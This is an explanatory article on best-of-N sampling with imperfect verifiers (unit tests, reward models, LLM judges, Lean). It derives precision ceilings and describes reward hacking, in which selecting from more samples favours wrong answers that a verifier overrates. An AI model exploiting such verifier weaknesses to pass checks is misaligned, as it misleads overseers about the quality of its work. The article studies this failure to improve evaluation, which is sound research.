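# Best-of-N sampling with imperfect verifiers: why accuracy levels off and how reward hacking appears

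## What is best-of-N sampling, and what can a verifier get wrong?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt N times, a verifier scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A verifier is anything that judges candidate answers without access to the correct answer, such as a set of software tests or a second language model. The N answers differ because a language model samples each piece of text from a probability distribution, so a hundred attempts at one problem may include correct solutions, near misses and nonsense. The method depends on good answers being easier to recognize than to produce. They often are, but verifiers make mistakes, and drawing more samples doesn't correct them.

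### Five answers to one prompt

In one of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, the task is to write a Python function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. Suppose a model writes five programs for this problem, and the verifier runs each one on three pairs of lists. The correct outputs are [], [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

| What the program does | Three tests | Correct? |
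|---|---|---|
| Finds the common elements, sorts them, returns a list | passes | yes |
| Does the same, but passes the sorted list through a set at the end | passes | no |
| Finds and sorts the common elements, returns a tuple | fails | yes |
| Returns the common elements in the order of the first list | fails | no |
| Returns the sorted elements of both lists together | fails | no |

The verifier gives two programs the same passing score, so the system picks between them at random and returns the faulty one half the time. ChatGPT wrote the faulty program, and Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that it passes HumanEval's tests. A Python set does not keep its elements in sorted order, though numbers like 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out sorted. When both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, the function returns 8, 1, 6.

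The other four programs are made-up examples. The one that returns a tuple (a list that cannot change) satisfies the request, which didn't say which container to use. It still fails because Python treats a tuple and a list as unequal.

### Coverage

Best-of-N succeeds when at least one sample is correct and the verifier picks a correct one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct sample exists times the probability that the system selects a correct one if it does.

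Researchers call the probability that at least one of N samples is correct *coverage*, or pass@N. If a single sample is correct with probability p (this is pass@1), it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, five samples give coverage of 41%, ten give 65% and fifty give over 99%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p gives coverage estimates that are far too high. Iyengar gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model's single-sample accuracy averages 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and drawing ten samples instead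 of one helps little on those.

Nobody knows p exactly for a real problem, so researchers estimate coverage from a pool of samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and counted the correct ones. If c of the M answers in the pool are correct, the chance that a random subset of N contains at least one correct answer is 1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two of the five programs above are correct, so a random pair includes a correct program with probability 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

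### How verifiers err

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers has a true-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and a false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In the example, the tests accept one of two correct programs and one of three wrong ones, so the rates are 1/2 and 1/3.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that rejecting correct answers is usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones (false positives), because the system can keep sampling until a correct answer is accepted. More sampling does not lower the false-positive rate, however, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct.

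**Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They typically err by accepting code that fails on an input nobody tested. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem. When Liu and colleagues raised that average to 764.1 with automatically generated inputs, the measured pass rates of the 26 models they tested fell by as much as 28.9%.

**Reward models** are neural networks that give each answer a numerical score. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) minimised the loss −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

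Reward models typically err by giving credit for surface features. The one that Stiennon and colleagues trained favoured long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time. Developers have since worked to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that several newer ones penalise wordiness so heavily that they score some concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones. The models also penalised hedging. When the correct answer opened with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average.

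**Language-model judges** are general-purpose models prompted to assess an answer. They tend to accept what they are given, even when it is wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback (the false-positive rate). Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. These judges are now more than a year old and the task is awkward, so the exact rates may not apply to other models or tasks. *SLMJury* (2026) found a milder lean towards acceptance in small models, where 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers.

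**Proof checkers** come closest to a perfect verifier. The best known is Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI expects false positives from Lean to be "exceedingly rare", provided that the formal statement is the right one. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the intended problem, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. One formalisation they found keeps an inequality from the original problem but drops the instruction to determine when equality holds, so a prover can pass without solving that part.

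Such mistakes are hard to catch automatically. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted library of statistical theory in Lean, reports three wrong formal statements that passed several rounds of the AI's own review before a person found counterexamples. The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a proper kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

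### Accepting answers and ranking them

A system can use a verifier to accept or reject each answer separately and return any accepted one, or to rank all the answers by score and return the top one. Many verifiers can be used either way. With a test suite, for example, the system can accept only programs that pass every test, or it can rank programs by how many tests they pass. Reward models are suited to ranking because their scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

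The choice may hardly matter at small N, but it does at large N. Under the accept/reject rule, once N is large enough that the verifier almost always accepts at least one answer to a given problem, the returned answer is in effect a random draw from the accepted answers. More samples add accepted answers of the same average quality, so the chance of success stays the same. Iyengar proves that under this rule, with independent samples, the chance of success on a given problem never falls as N grows.

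Ranking gives no such guarantee. The winning score rises as N increases, so accuracy comes to depend on how reliable the verifier is at the very top of its scale, where it may be much more or much less reliable than average. Suppose 90% of the answers a reward model scores above 0.8 are correct, but most of the very few it scores above 0.99 are confidently wrong. With ten samples, the winner will usually score between 0.8 and 0.99 and probably be correct, but with ten thousand it will usually score above 0.99 and probably be wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe this as a race between two maxima, in which the system returns a correct answer only if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. If the top scores belong mostly to correct answers, ranking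 does better than a random pick among accepted answers. Which case applies has to be measured for each verifier.

### Origin and present use

Best-of-N with learned verifiers goes back to two papers from OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to test how selecting hard for a metric affected the quality of Reddit post summaries. Selecting by ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a lower level of human approval, than selecting by a reward model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied best-of-N to school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time they drew 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one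 the verifier ranked highest. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that their labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

Iyengar calls sampling many candidates and keeping one "a standard way" to raise the accuracy of language models and agents. In software engineering, an agent may attempt the same code change several times, and a trained verifier or a set of generated tests selects the version to submit. Developers also use the method to collect training data, keeping the solutions that pass a verifier and training the next model on them. Wrong solutions that pass the verifier also end up in the training data. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted solutions to mathematics problems and found that the share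 of false positives rises with the number of samples a problem needs before one passes.

In research mathematics, the proof checker Lean is a much stronger verifier. Epoch AI used it to check proofs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved two problems when given one attempt at each, and five at least once over repeated attempts. Epoch AI also raised the budgets and varied the set-up between attempts, so repetition alone may not account for the difference.

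### Reward hacking, plateaus and declines

The *true reward* is the quality people want from an answer, and the *proxy reward* is the verifier's estimate of it. Reward hacking in selection means choosing answers with a high proxy reward but a low true reward, so that selecting from more answers lowers quality. Most writing on reward hacking concerns training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), for example, describes how optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true objective. Best-of-N involves no training during selection, and the model that writes the answers needs neither information about the verifier nor any intent to deceive. An answer can rank first because it is good or because the verifier has overrated it, and a larger N gives more chances for an extreme overrating.

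Verifier errors sometimes make accuracy level off without causing reward hacking, even though additional samples include correct answers to more problems. Brown and colleagues saw this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. The largest accuracy gain when majority voting or a reward model chose the answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

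A decline means that accuracy is lower at a large N than at a smaller one. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's choices improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to solutions that "fool the verifier". Yano and colleagues call this rise and fall reward hacking.

A decline in accuracy is worse than a plateau, which only wastes computation, because a decline means that sampling more candidates makes the answers worse. It is also easy to miss. Adding candidates can never lower the highest verifier score in the pool, so anyone who watches only these scores will see steady improvement even as accuracy falls.

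## Why does accuracy level off when correct answers keep turning up?

When a verifier accepts or rejects each answer separately, accuracy cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct. Accuracy approaches this limit as more answers are sampled.

### The success formula

Take one problem that the model solves with probability p per sample. The verifier has true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f. A single sample is then both correct and accepted with probability

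a = tp

and accepted, whether correct or not, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

Suppose the system draws answers one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts. It returns a correct answer on draw k if the verifier rejects the k − 1 answers before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and draw k is both correct and accepted, which has probability a. Adding this up over N draws gives a geometric series:

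accuracy = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N − 1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The formula also holds if the system draws all N answers first and then picks one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar proves this by shuffling the answers, which makes the first accepted one equally likely to be any of the accepted ones. Either way, the system fails if the verifier accepts nothing.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s, the precision ceiling, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N.

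With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.27 and s is 0.34, so the ceiling is 79%. Accuracy is 27% with one sample, slightly below the model's own 30% because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct answers. With ten samples, accuracy is 78%, almost at the ceiling, while coverage is 97%. From then on, nearly every failure occurs because the system returns a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

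The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before verification, the odds that an answer is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 9 in this example. Three things follow:

- The ceiling depends on the problem as well as the verifier. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, the same verifier gives a ceiling of 8%.
- High ceilings need very low false-positive rates. To reach 99% on the problem with p = 0.3, f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%.
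- Rejecting correct answers lowers the ceiling too, unless f is zero. Halving t has exactly the same effect on it as doubling f. Repeating the check helps only if it raises the ratio t/f.

A small run may show no sign of the ceiling. Iyengar proves that accuracy is at most N × f lower than it would be with a verifier whose f is 0. If f is 0.1%, accuracy with ten samples drops by at most one percentage point, and the verifier looks nearly free of false positives. At ten thousand samples, N × f is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

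The formula assumes that samples for a given problem are independent. Iyengar notes that duplicate or near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias the formula's predictions, especially at large N.

### Easy and hard problems

A mix of easy and hard problems lowers the average ceiling as well as coverage. The table compares two made-up benchmarks where the model's single-sample accuracy is 30%. In one, every problem has p = 0.3, and in the other, half the problems have p = 0.59 and half have p = 0.01. The verifier is the same as before.

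| Samples | Coverage, all p = 0.3 | Accuracy, all p = 0.3 | Coverage, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 30% | 27% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 55% | 49% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 82% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 51% |

On the mixed benchmark, coverage rises by 45 points between ten samples and a thousand, but accuracy rises by only about one. The new correct answers are all on the hard problems, where the system is least likely to pick a correct answer because the verifier accepts eleven wrong answers for every correct one.

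Problems in real benchmarks vary in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how this variation affects coverage, using samples from the small Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH. The chance that every attempt fails on a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this chance over the benchmark falls much more slowly, as a power law.

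The share of problems left unsolved shrinks slowly because a small group of problems is very hard. After N samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a solve rate per sample below about 1/N. If the share of problems with a solve rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unsolved share falls roughly as N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a tail of hard problems always produces a power law in coverage, and that, under mild conditions, a power law in coverage requires such a tail.

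The two kinds of decline require very different numbers of samples. If every problem has p = 0.3, two more samples halve the unsolved share, but if b = 0.3, halving it takes about ten times as many samples as have already been drawn. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, at the same average solve rate, a wider spread in difficulty can only lower coverage.

False-positive rates also vary between problems, which can make the plateau harder to see. Iyengar shows that if f stays above some minimum on every problem, average accuracy approaches its ceiling exponentially fast. If f is close to zero on many problems, the approach can be much slower, and accuracy may still be rising at large N.

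### Answers that pass late

On any one problem, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first, because the attempts are independent. But across a benchmark, answers accepted later are less likely to be correct. Easy problems usually produce an accepted answer right away, so the problems that remain after several rejections are mostly hard.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of problem, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58% of the total and have a solve rate of 0.87. The rest have a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. That share rises to 42% among programs that first pass on the second attempt and 58% among those that first pass on the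 third, then levels off at about 63%.

These later attempts still raise accuracy because a problem with no accepted answer already counts as a failure. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the best N can be very small.

The human audit in *Mining or Synthesis?* shows how large this effect can be in mathematics. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a verifier compared each final answer with a reference answer. The paper grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one pass and one failure. Three mathematics PhDs then reviewed 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from.

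| Attempts needed | Passing solutions judged false positives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the step from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be. Ratings by two language-model judges, each covering 1,000 solutions per group, showed the same trend at much lower levels. The stricter judge rejected 12%, 18% and 24% of solutions.

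Solutions with unsound reasoning also count as false positives here, even when the final answer is correct. One Llama model's solution contains several lines of meaningless text and then gives 2.414, which is √2 + 1 to three decimal places and matches the reference. These percentages overstate the harm to a user who needs only the final answer. They matter more when developers train a model on the accepted solutions, which was the purpose of the sampling in this case.

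The paper also derives the trend mathematically. Each failed attempt lowers the estimate of the model's solve rate on that problem, which raises the estimated share of wrong answers among those that pass. The derivation simplifies by assuming the same false-positive rate on every problem, but the audit supports the same trend without that assumption.

### Voting and reward models

Many tasks have no test suite or proof checker, so systems choose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model. Brown and colleagues compared three such methods on samples from two Llama 3 models, using problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first method returned the most common final answer, the second returned the answer with the highest reward-model score, and the third took a vote weighted by those scores. Accuracy levelled off at around 100 samples for all three methods,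 while coverage continued to rise above 95%.

Iyengar reanalysed these samples in 2026 as part of work on SPLIT, a method that fits the success formula to a small labelled trial and uses it to divide a computing budget between models, samples and verification. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, majority-vote accuracy stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. When Iyengar applied a simulated verifier with known error rates to the real correctness labels, accuracy levelled off at the ceiling the formula predicts. The simulation confirms that the formula works with a realistic mix of problem difficulties, but it can't show whether real verifiers make independent errors.

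Voting has a different ceiling from accept/reject verification. As N grows, the most common answer becomes the one the model is most likely to give, so voting accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. A correct answer that appears in 1% of samples adds to coverage, but at large N it loses the vote if some wrong answer appears in 20%.

Bay and Yearick measured this ceiling on 500 MATH problems, with 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At least one sample was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 samples. The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly in more than half of its samples. So on more than half of the problems that voting got right, most samples were wrong, but the correct answer was still the most common because the wrong answers were scattered.

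Reward models could in principle do better than voting, because they can score a rare answer highly. Accuracy would equal coverage with a perfect reward model, but it would be no better than with voting if the model scored answers only by how common they were.

Brown and colleagues checked whether the reasoning in correct samples could help a verifier recognise them, since a model might reach the right number through faulty steps. They read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found that the reasoning was sound in over 90%. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem whose reference answer was wrong.

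This is a much better record than in *Mining or Synthesis?*, perhaps because GSM8K problems are short school exercises. It suggests that accuracy on GSM8K leveled off because of the selection methods, not because the solutions lacked usable evidence. Brown and colleagues tested only one reward model, from 2024, so accuracy may level off higher with a newer one.

### Weak models with unlimited attempts

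If more samples can make up for a weaker model, a cheap model with many attempts could replace an expensive one. Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

These results count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the project's tests. The same tests would both select the answer and grade it, so a faulty program that passes them counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues instead used the original tests from HumanEval and from MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, only as the verifier. They graded the accepted programs with the far larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

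Unlimited attempts can raise a model's accuracy only to its precision ceiling. So if a weak model's ceiling is below a strong model's single-attempt accuracy, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that, on both benchmarks, many of the weaker models had ceilings below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong.

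One accepted program, written by the small model CodeGen-6B, was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests contained only integers, so they didn't catch the error.

Stroebl and colleagues attribute this result largely to tasks with poor tests. The pattern is stronger among tasks where fewer than 90% of accepted programs are correct (70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks they analysed and 128 of the 321 from MBPP+). With a proof checker such as Lean, by contrast, f is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 100%, so a weak model with enough attempts can overtake a stronger one. Brown and colleagues observed this when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote Lean proofs.

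### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Iyengar reports that, across 17 models on HumanEval, stronger models had higher false-positive rates, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between false-positive rate and single-sample accuracy was 0.97. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but it appears to contradict their finding that weaker models produce more false positives.

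The two papers report different quantities. Iyengar's figure is the probability that the tests accept a wrong program, which is f in the formula. Stroebl and colleagues measured the probability that an accepted program is wrong, which is one minus the precision ceiling and also depends on how often the model writes wrong programs.

Suppose each model writes 10,000 programs and the tests accept every correct one. The false-positive rates below are Iyengar's, and the solve rates of 10% and 90% are made up.

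| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted (f) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 135 | 310 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| Precision ceiling | 88.1% | 96.7% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass about twenty times as often as the weak model's, but its accepted programs are still more reliable. A single attempt by the strong model is correct 90% of the time, above the weak model's ceiling of 88.1%, so both findings can be true of the same models.

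The strong model's f is higher, probably because its mistakes are subtler. A weak model often writes programs that fail on almost any input, while a strong model's errors may show up only in unusual cases that a short test suite misses.

Reward models show a similar pattern, but it is easier to correct than with a fixed set of pass/fail tests, because a reward model's acceptance threshold can be adjusted. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers to MATH problems from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With one fixed threshold for both versions, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would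 produce. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

Developers therefore need to remeasure a verifier's error rates whenever they change the base model. In the example above, a developer who used the weak model's f for the strong model would expect about 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, when the true figure would be 3.3%.

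## When does drawing more samples make the chosen answer worse?

When the verifier ranks answers, the score an answer needs to be chosen rises with N. The best of ten answers typically scores in the top tenth of everything the model might write, and the best of ten thousand in the top ten-thousandth. Ranking ten thousand answers therefore works much like an accept/reject test that passes one in ten thousand.

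The ratio t/f, which helps set the precision ceiling, therefore changes with N, where t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that score above the rising bar. Accuracy grows with N if t/f grows as the bar rises, but falls if wrong answers become relatively more common towards the top of the scale, because t/f then shrinks. One possible cause of such a fall is that a reward model's training data contain few examples with the highest scores.

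### A race between two maxima

Yano and colleagues describe a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Different features of the scores matter in this race at small and large N. With solve rate p, a pool of N samples contains about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones.

Let p be the probability that a sampled answer is correct, and q the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, ranking affects accuracy only if one answer is correct and the other wrong. Such a pair occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), and ranking then picks the correct answer with probability q, compared with one half for a random pick. Going from one sample to two therefore changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above one half. Developers usually train and test reward models on this kind of pairwise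 comparison.

At large N, only the upper tails matter. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly

μ + σ√(2 log m),

where log is the natural logarithm. The mean gives a fixed head start, while the standard deviation (the spread) multiplies a term that keeps growing. However large the head start, the group with the wider spread eventually wins.

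Combining the first step with the large-N limit gives four patterns. The conditions in the table assume normal scores with unequal spreads.

| Pattern as N grows | Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | correct answers | correct answers | 100% |
| Rise, then fall | correct answers | wrong answers | 0% |
| Fall, then recovery | wrong answers | correct answers | 100% |
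| Steady decline | wrong answers | wrong answers | 0% |

Reward hacking, in which accuracy rises and then falls, is the most misleading pattern because a small trial would show accuracy improving. The analysis also covers scores that aren't normally distributed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three standard forms for the distribution of the highest score, and the same comparison determines the outcome under each.

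Even when correct answers' scores have the wider spread, ranking can improve slowly as N grows. The chance that ranking fails shrinks only as a power of N, whereas the chance that N samples contain no correct answer shrinks exponentially. If the correct answers' spread is 1.2 times the wrong answers' spread, the ranking failure rate falls roughly as N^(−0.44), ignoring factors that change more slowly. Halving that rate takes about five times as many samples.

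### Where the two maxima draw level

Suppose correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the wider spread. Setting the two approximate maxima equal, and ignoring the difference between pN and (1 − p)N, gives the crossover

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

The exponent makes n* very sensitive to the spreads. With a mean gap of 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when the spread gap is 0.5, about 259 when it is 0.3, and about 268,000 when it is 0.2, which is far more than most systems would draw. Two reward models with similar average accuracy can therefore behave very differently at N = 1,000.

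Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale, not the exact N at which accuracy peaks. A direct calculation for two made-up problems shows the difference between n* and the exact peak. In both problems, p is 0.5, the correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers' scores have mean 0.

| Samples | Accuracy, wrong-answer spread 1.3 (n* ≈ 259) | Accuracy, wrong-answer spread 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) |
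|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 63% |
| 100 | 68% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 6% |

With the wider spread, accuracy peaks at about five samples, close to n*. With the narrower spread, it peaks at about 15 samples and falls to about 64% by n* = 259. One reason the peak comes so far before n* is that accuracy starts to fall as soon as the correct answers' lead begins to shrink, while they are still ahead. The approximation is also crude at this size, since √(2 log 259) is 3.3 but the highest of 259 standard normal draws averages only about 2.8. Yano and colleagues found good agreement between n* and the peaks of their simulated curves, so the size of the error depends on the values chosen.

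### Tests on real reward models

To see which patterns occur in practice, Yano and colleagues scored the samples that Brown and colleagues had released for *Large Language Monkeys*. The data contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, with problems from MATH, GSM8K, CodeContests (competitive programming) and MiniF2F (formal mathematics). Yano and colleagues used six reward models: four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the Allen Institute for AI's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, and RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. For each N, they drew N answers at random, picked the one with the highest score, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

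Correct answers had the higher mean score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of all cases, correct answers had the higher mean but wrong answers had the wider spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy in these cases rises and then falls as more samples are drawn. About 18% of cases meet the condition for steady improvement, 10% for steady decline and 1% for a late recovery.

Averages over whole datasets show a similar pattern. Yano and colleagues report them for six reward models on each of three combinations of dataset and model, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both exceptions were on MATH, with the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-4B.

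Overall accuracy rose for all four reward models in the table below, but it should have dropped if accuracy were really falling toward zero in 71% of cases. The last two columns cover only the cases where the researchers identified reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
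| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The last two columns show that hacking can be severe on some problems while the benchmark average improves. They don't show how common hacking is, because picking out the hacking cases makes some decline in those columns inevitable. Yano and colleagues found hacking most often with RAMO, and they use n* in a rule for stopping early.

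Two things probably explain why so many cases meet the condition while average accuracy still rises. In many of them, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 samples. The spread of scores is also an imperfect guide to the upper tail. On GSM8K, for five of the six reward models, the scores of both correct and wrong answers have a longer tail on the low side. Wrong answers can then have the wider spread because of a few very low scores, which don't affect which answer is chosen.

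The normal distribution also often fits poorly. Yano and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test on the scores of wrong answers to MATH problems from the small model Pythia-12B. A normal curve passed in 45% of cases for the Skywork model built on Llama, but in only 9% for the one built on Qwen3-8B. The 71% figure is better read as the share of cases in which accuracy could fall than as the share in which it will. The analysis of the race doesn't depend on normal scores, but applying it requires knowing how the top scores behave.

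### The earlier account: reward-model overoptimisation

The best-known study of this decline is older and measures answer quality with a reward score rather than as correct or wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as selection by a proxy reward becomes stronger. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. Best-of-N then selected answers by proxy score, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

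Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's own distribution. For best-of-N they used the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence between best-of-N answers and the model's ordinary answers can be calculated from their ranks. Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. The rank of a random answer is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of N has density N·u^(N − 1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(N·u^(N − 1)) over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

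With d = √KL, the gold reward, measured relative to a single sample, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The α term is the initial gain from selection, and the β term is the damage that eventually overtakes it. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at about 1,400 samples, but losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-N gets into trouble slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

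Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so selection could be stronger before the gold reward began to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

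Their explanation separates two kinds of error. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection partly rewards lucky noise. The true reward then rises less than the proxy score, but it still rises. The expected gain is a fixed share of the proxy's gain:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

Noise of this kind can't produce a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Under Yano and colleagues' condition, even normally distributed noise can cause a decline if wrong answers get more of it than correct ones.

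The divergence formula turned out to be an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* with a model that has two equally likely answers, one of which the verifier prefers. Drawing more samples can at most make the system always return the preferred answer. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000.

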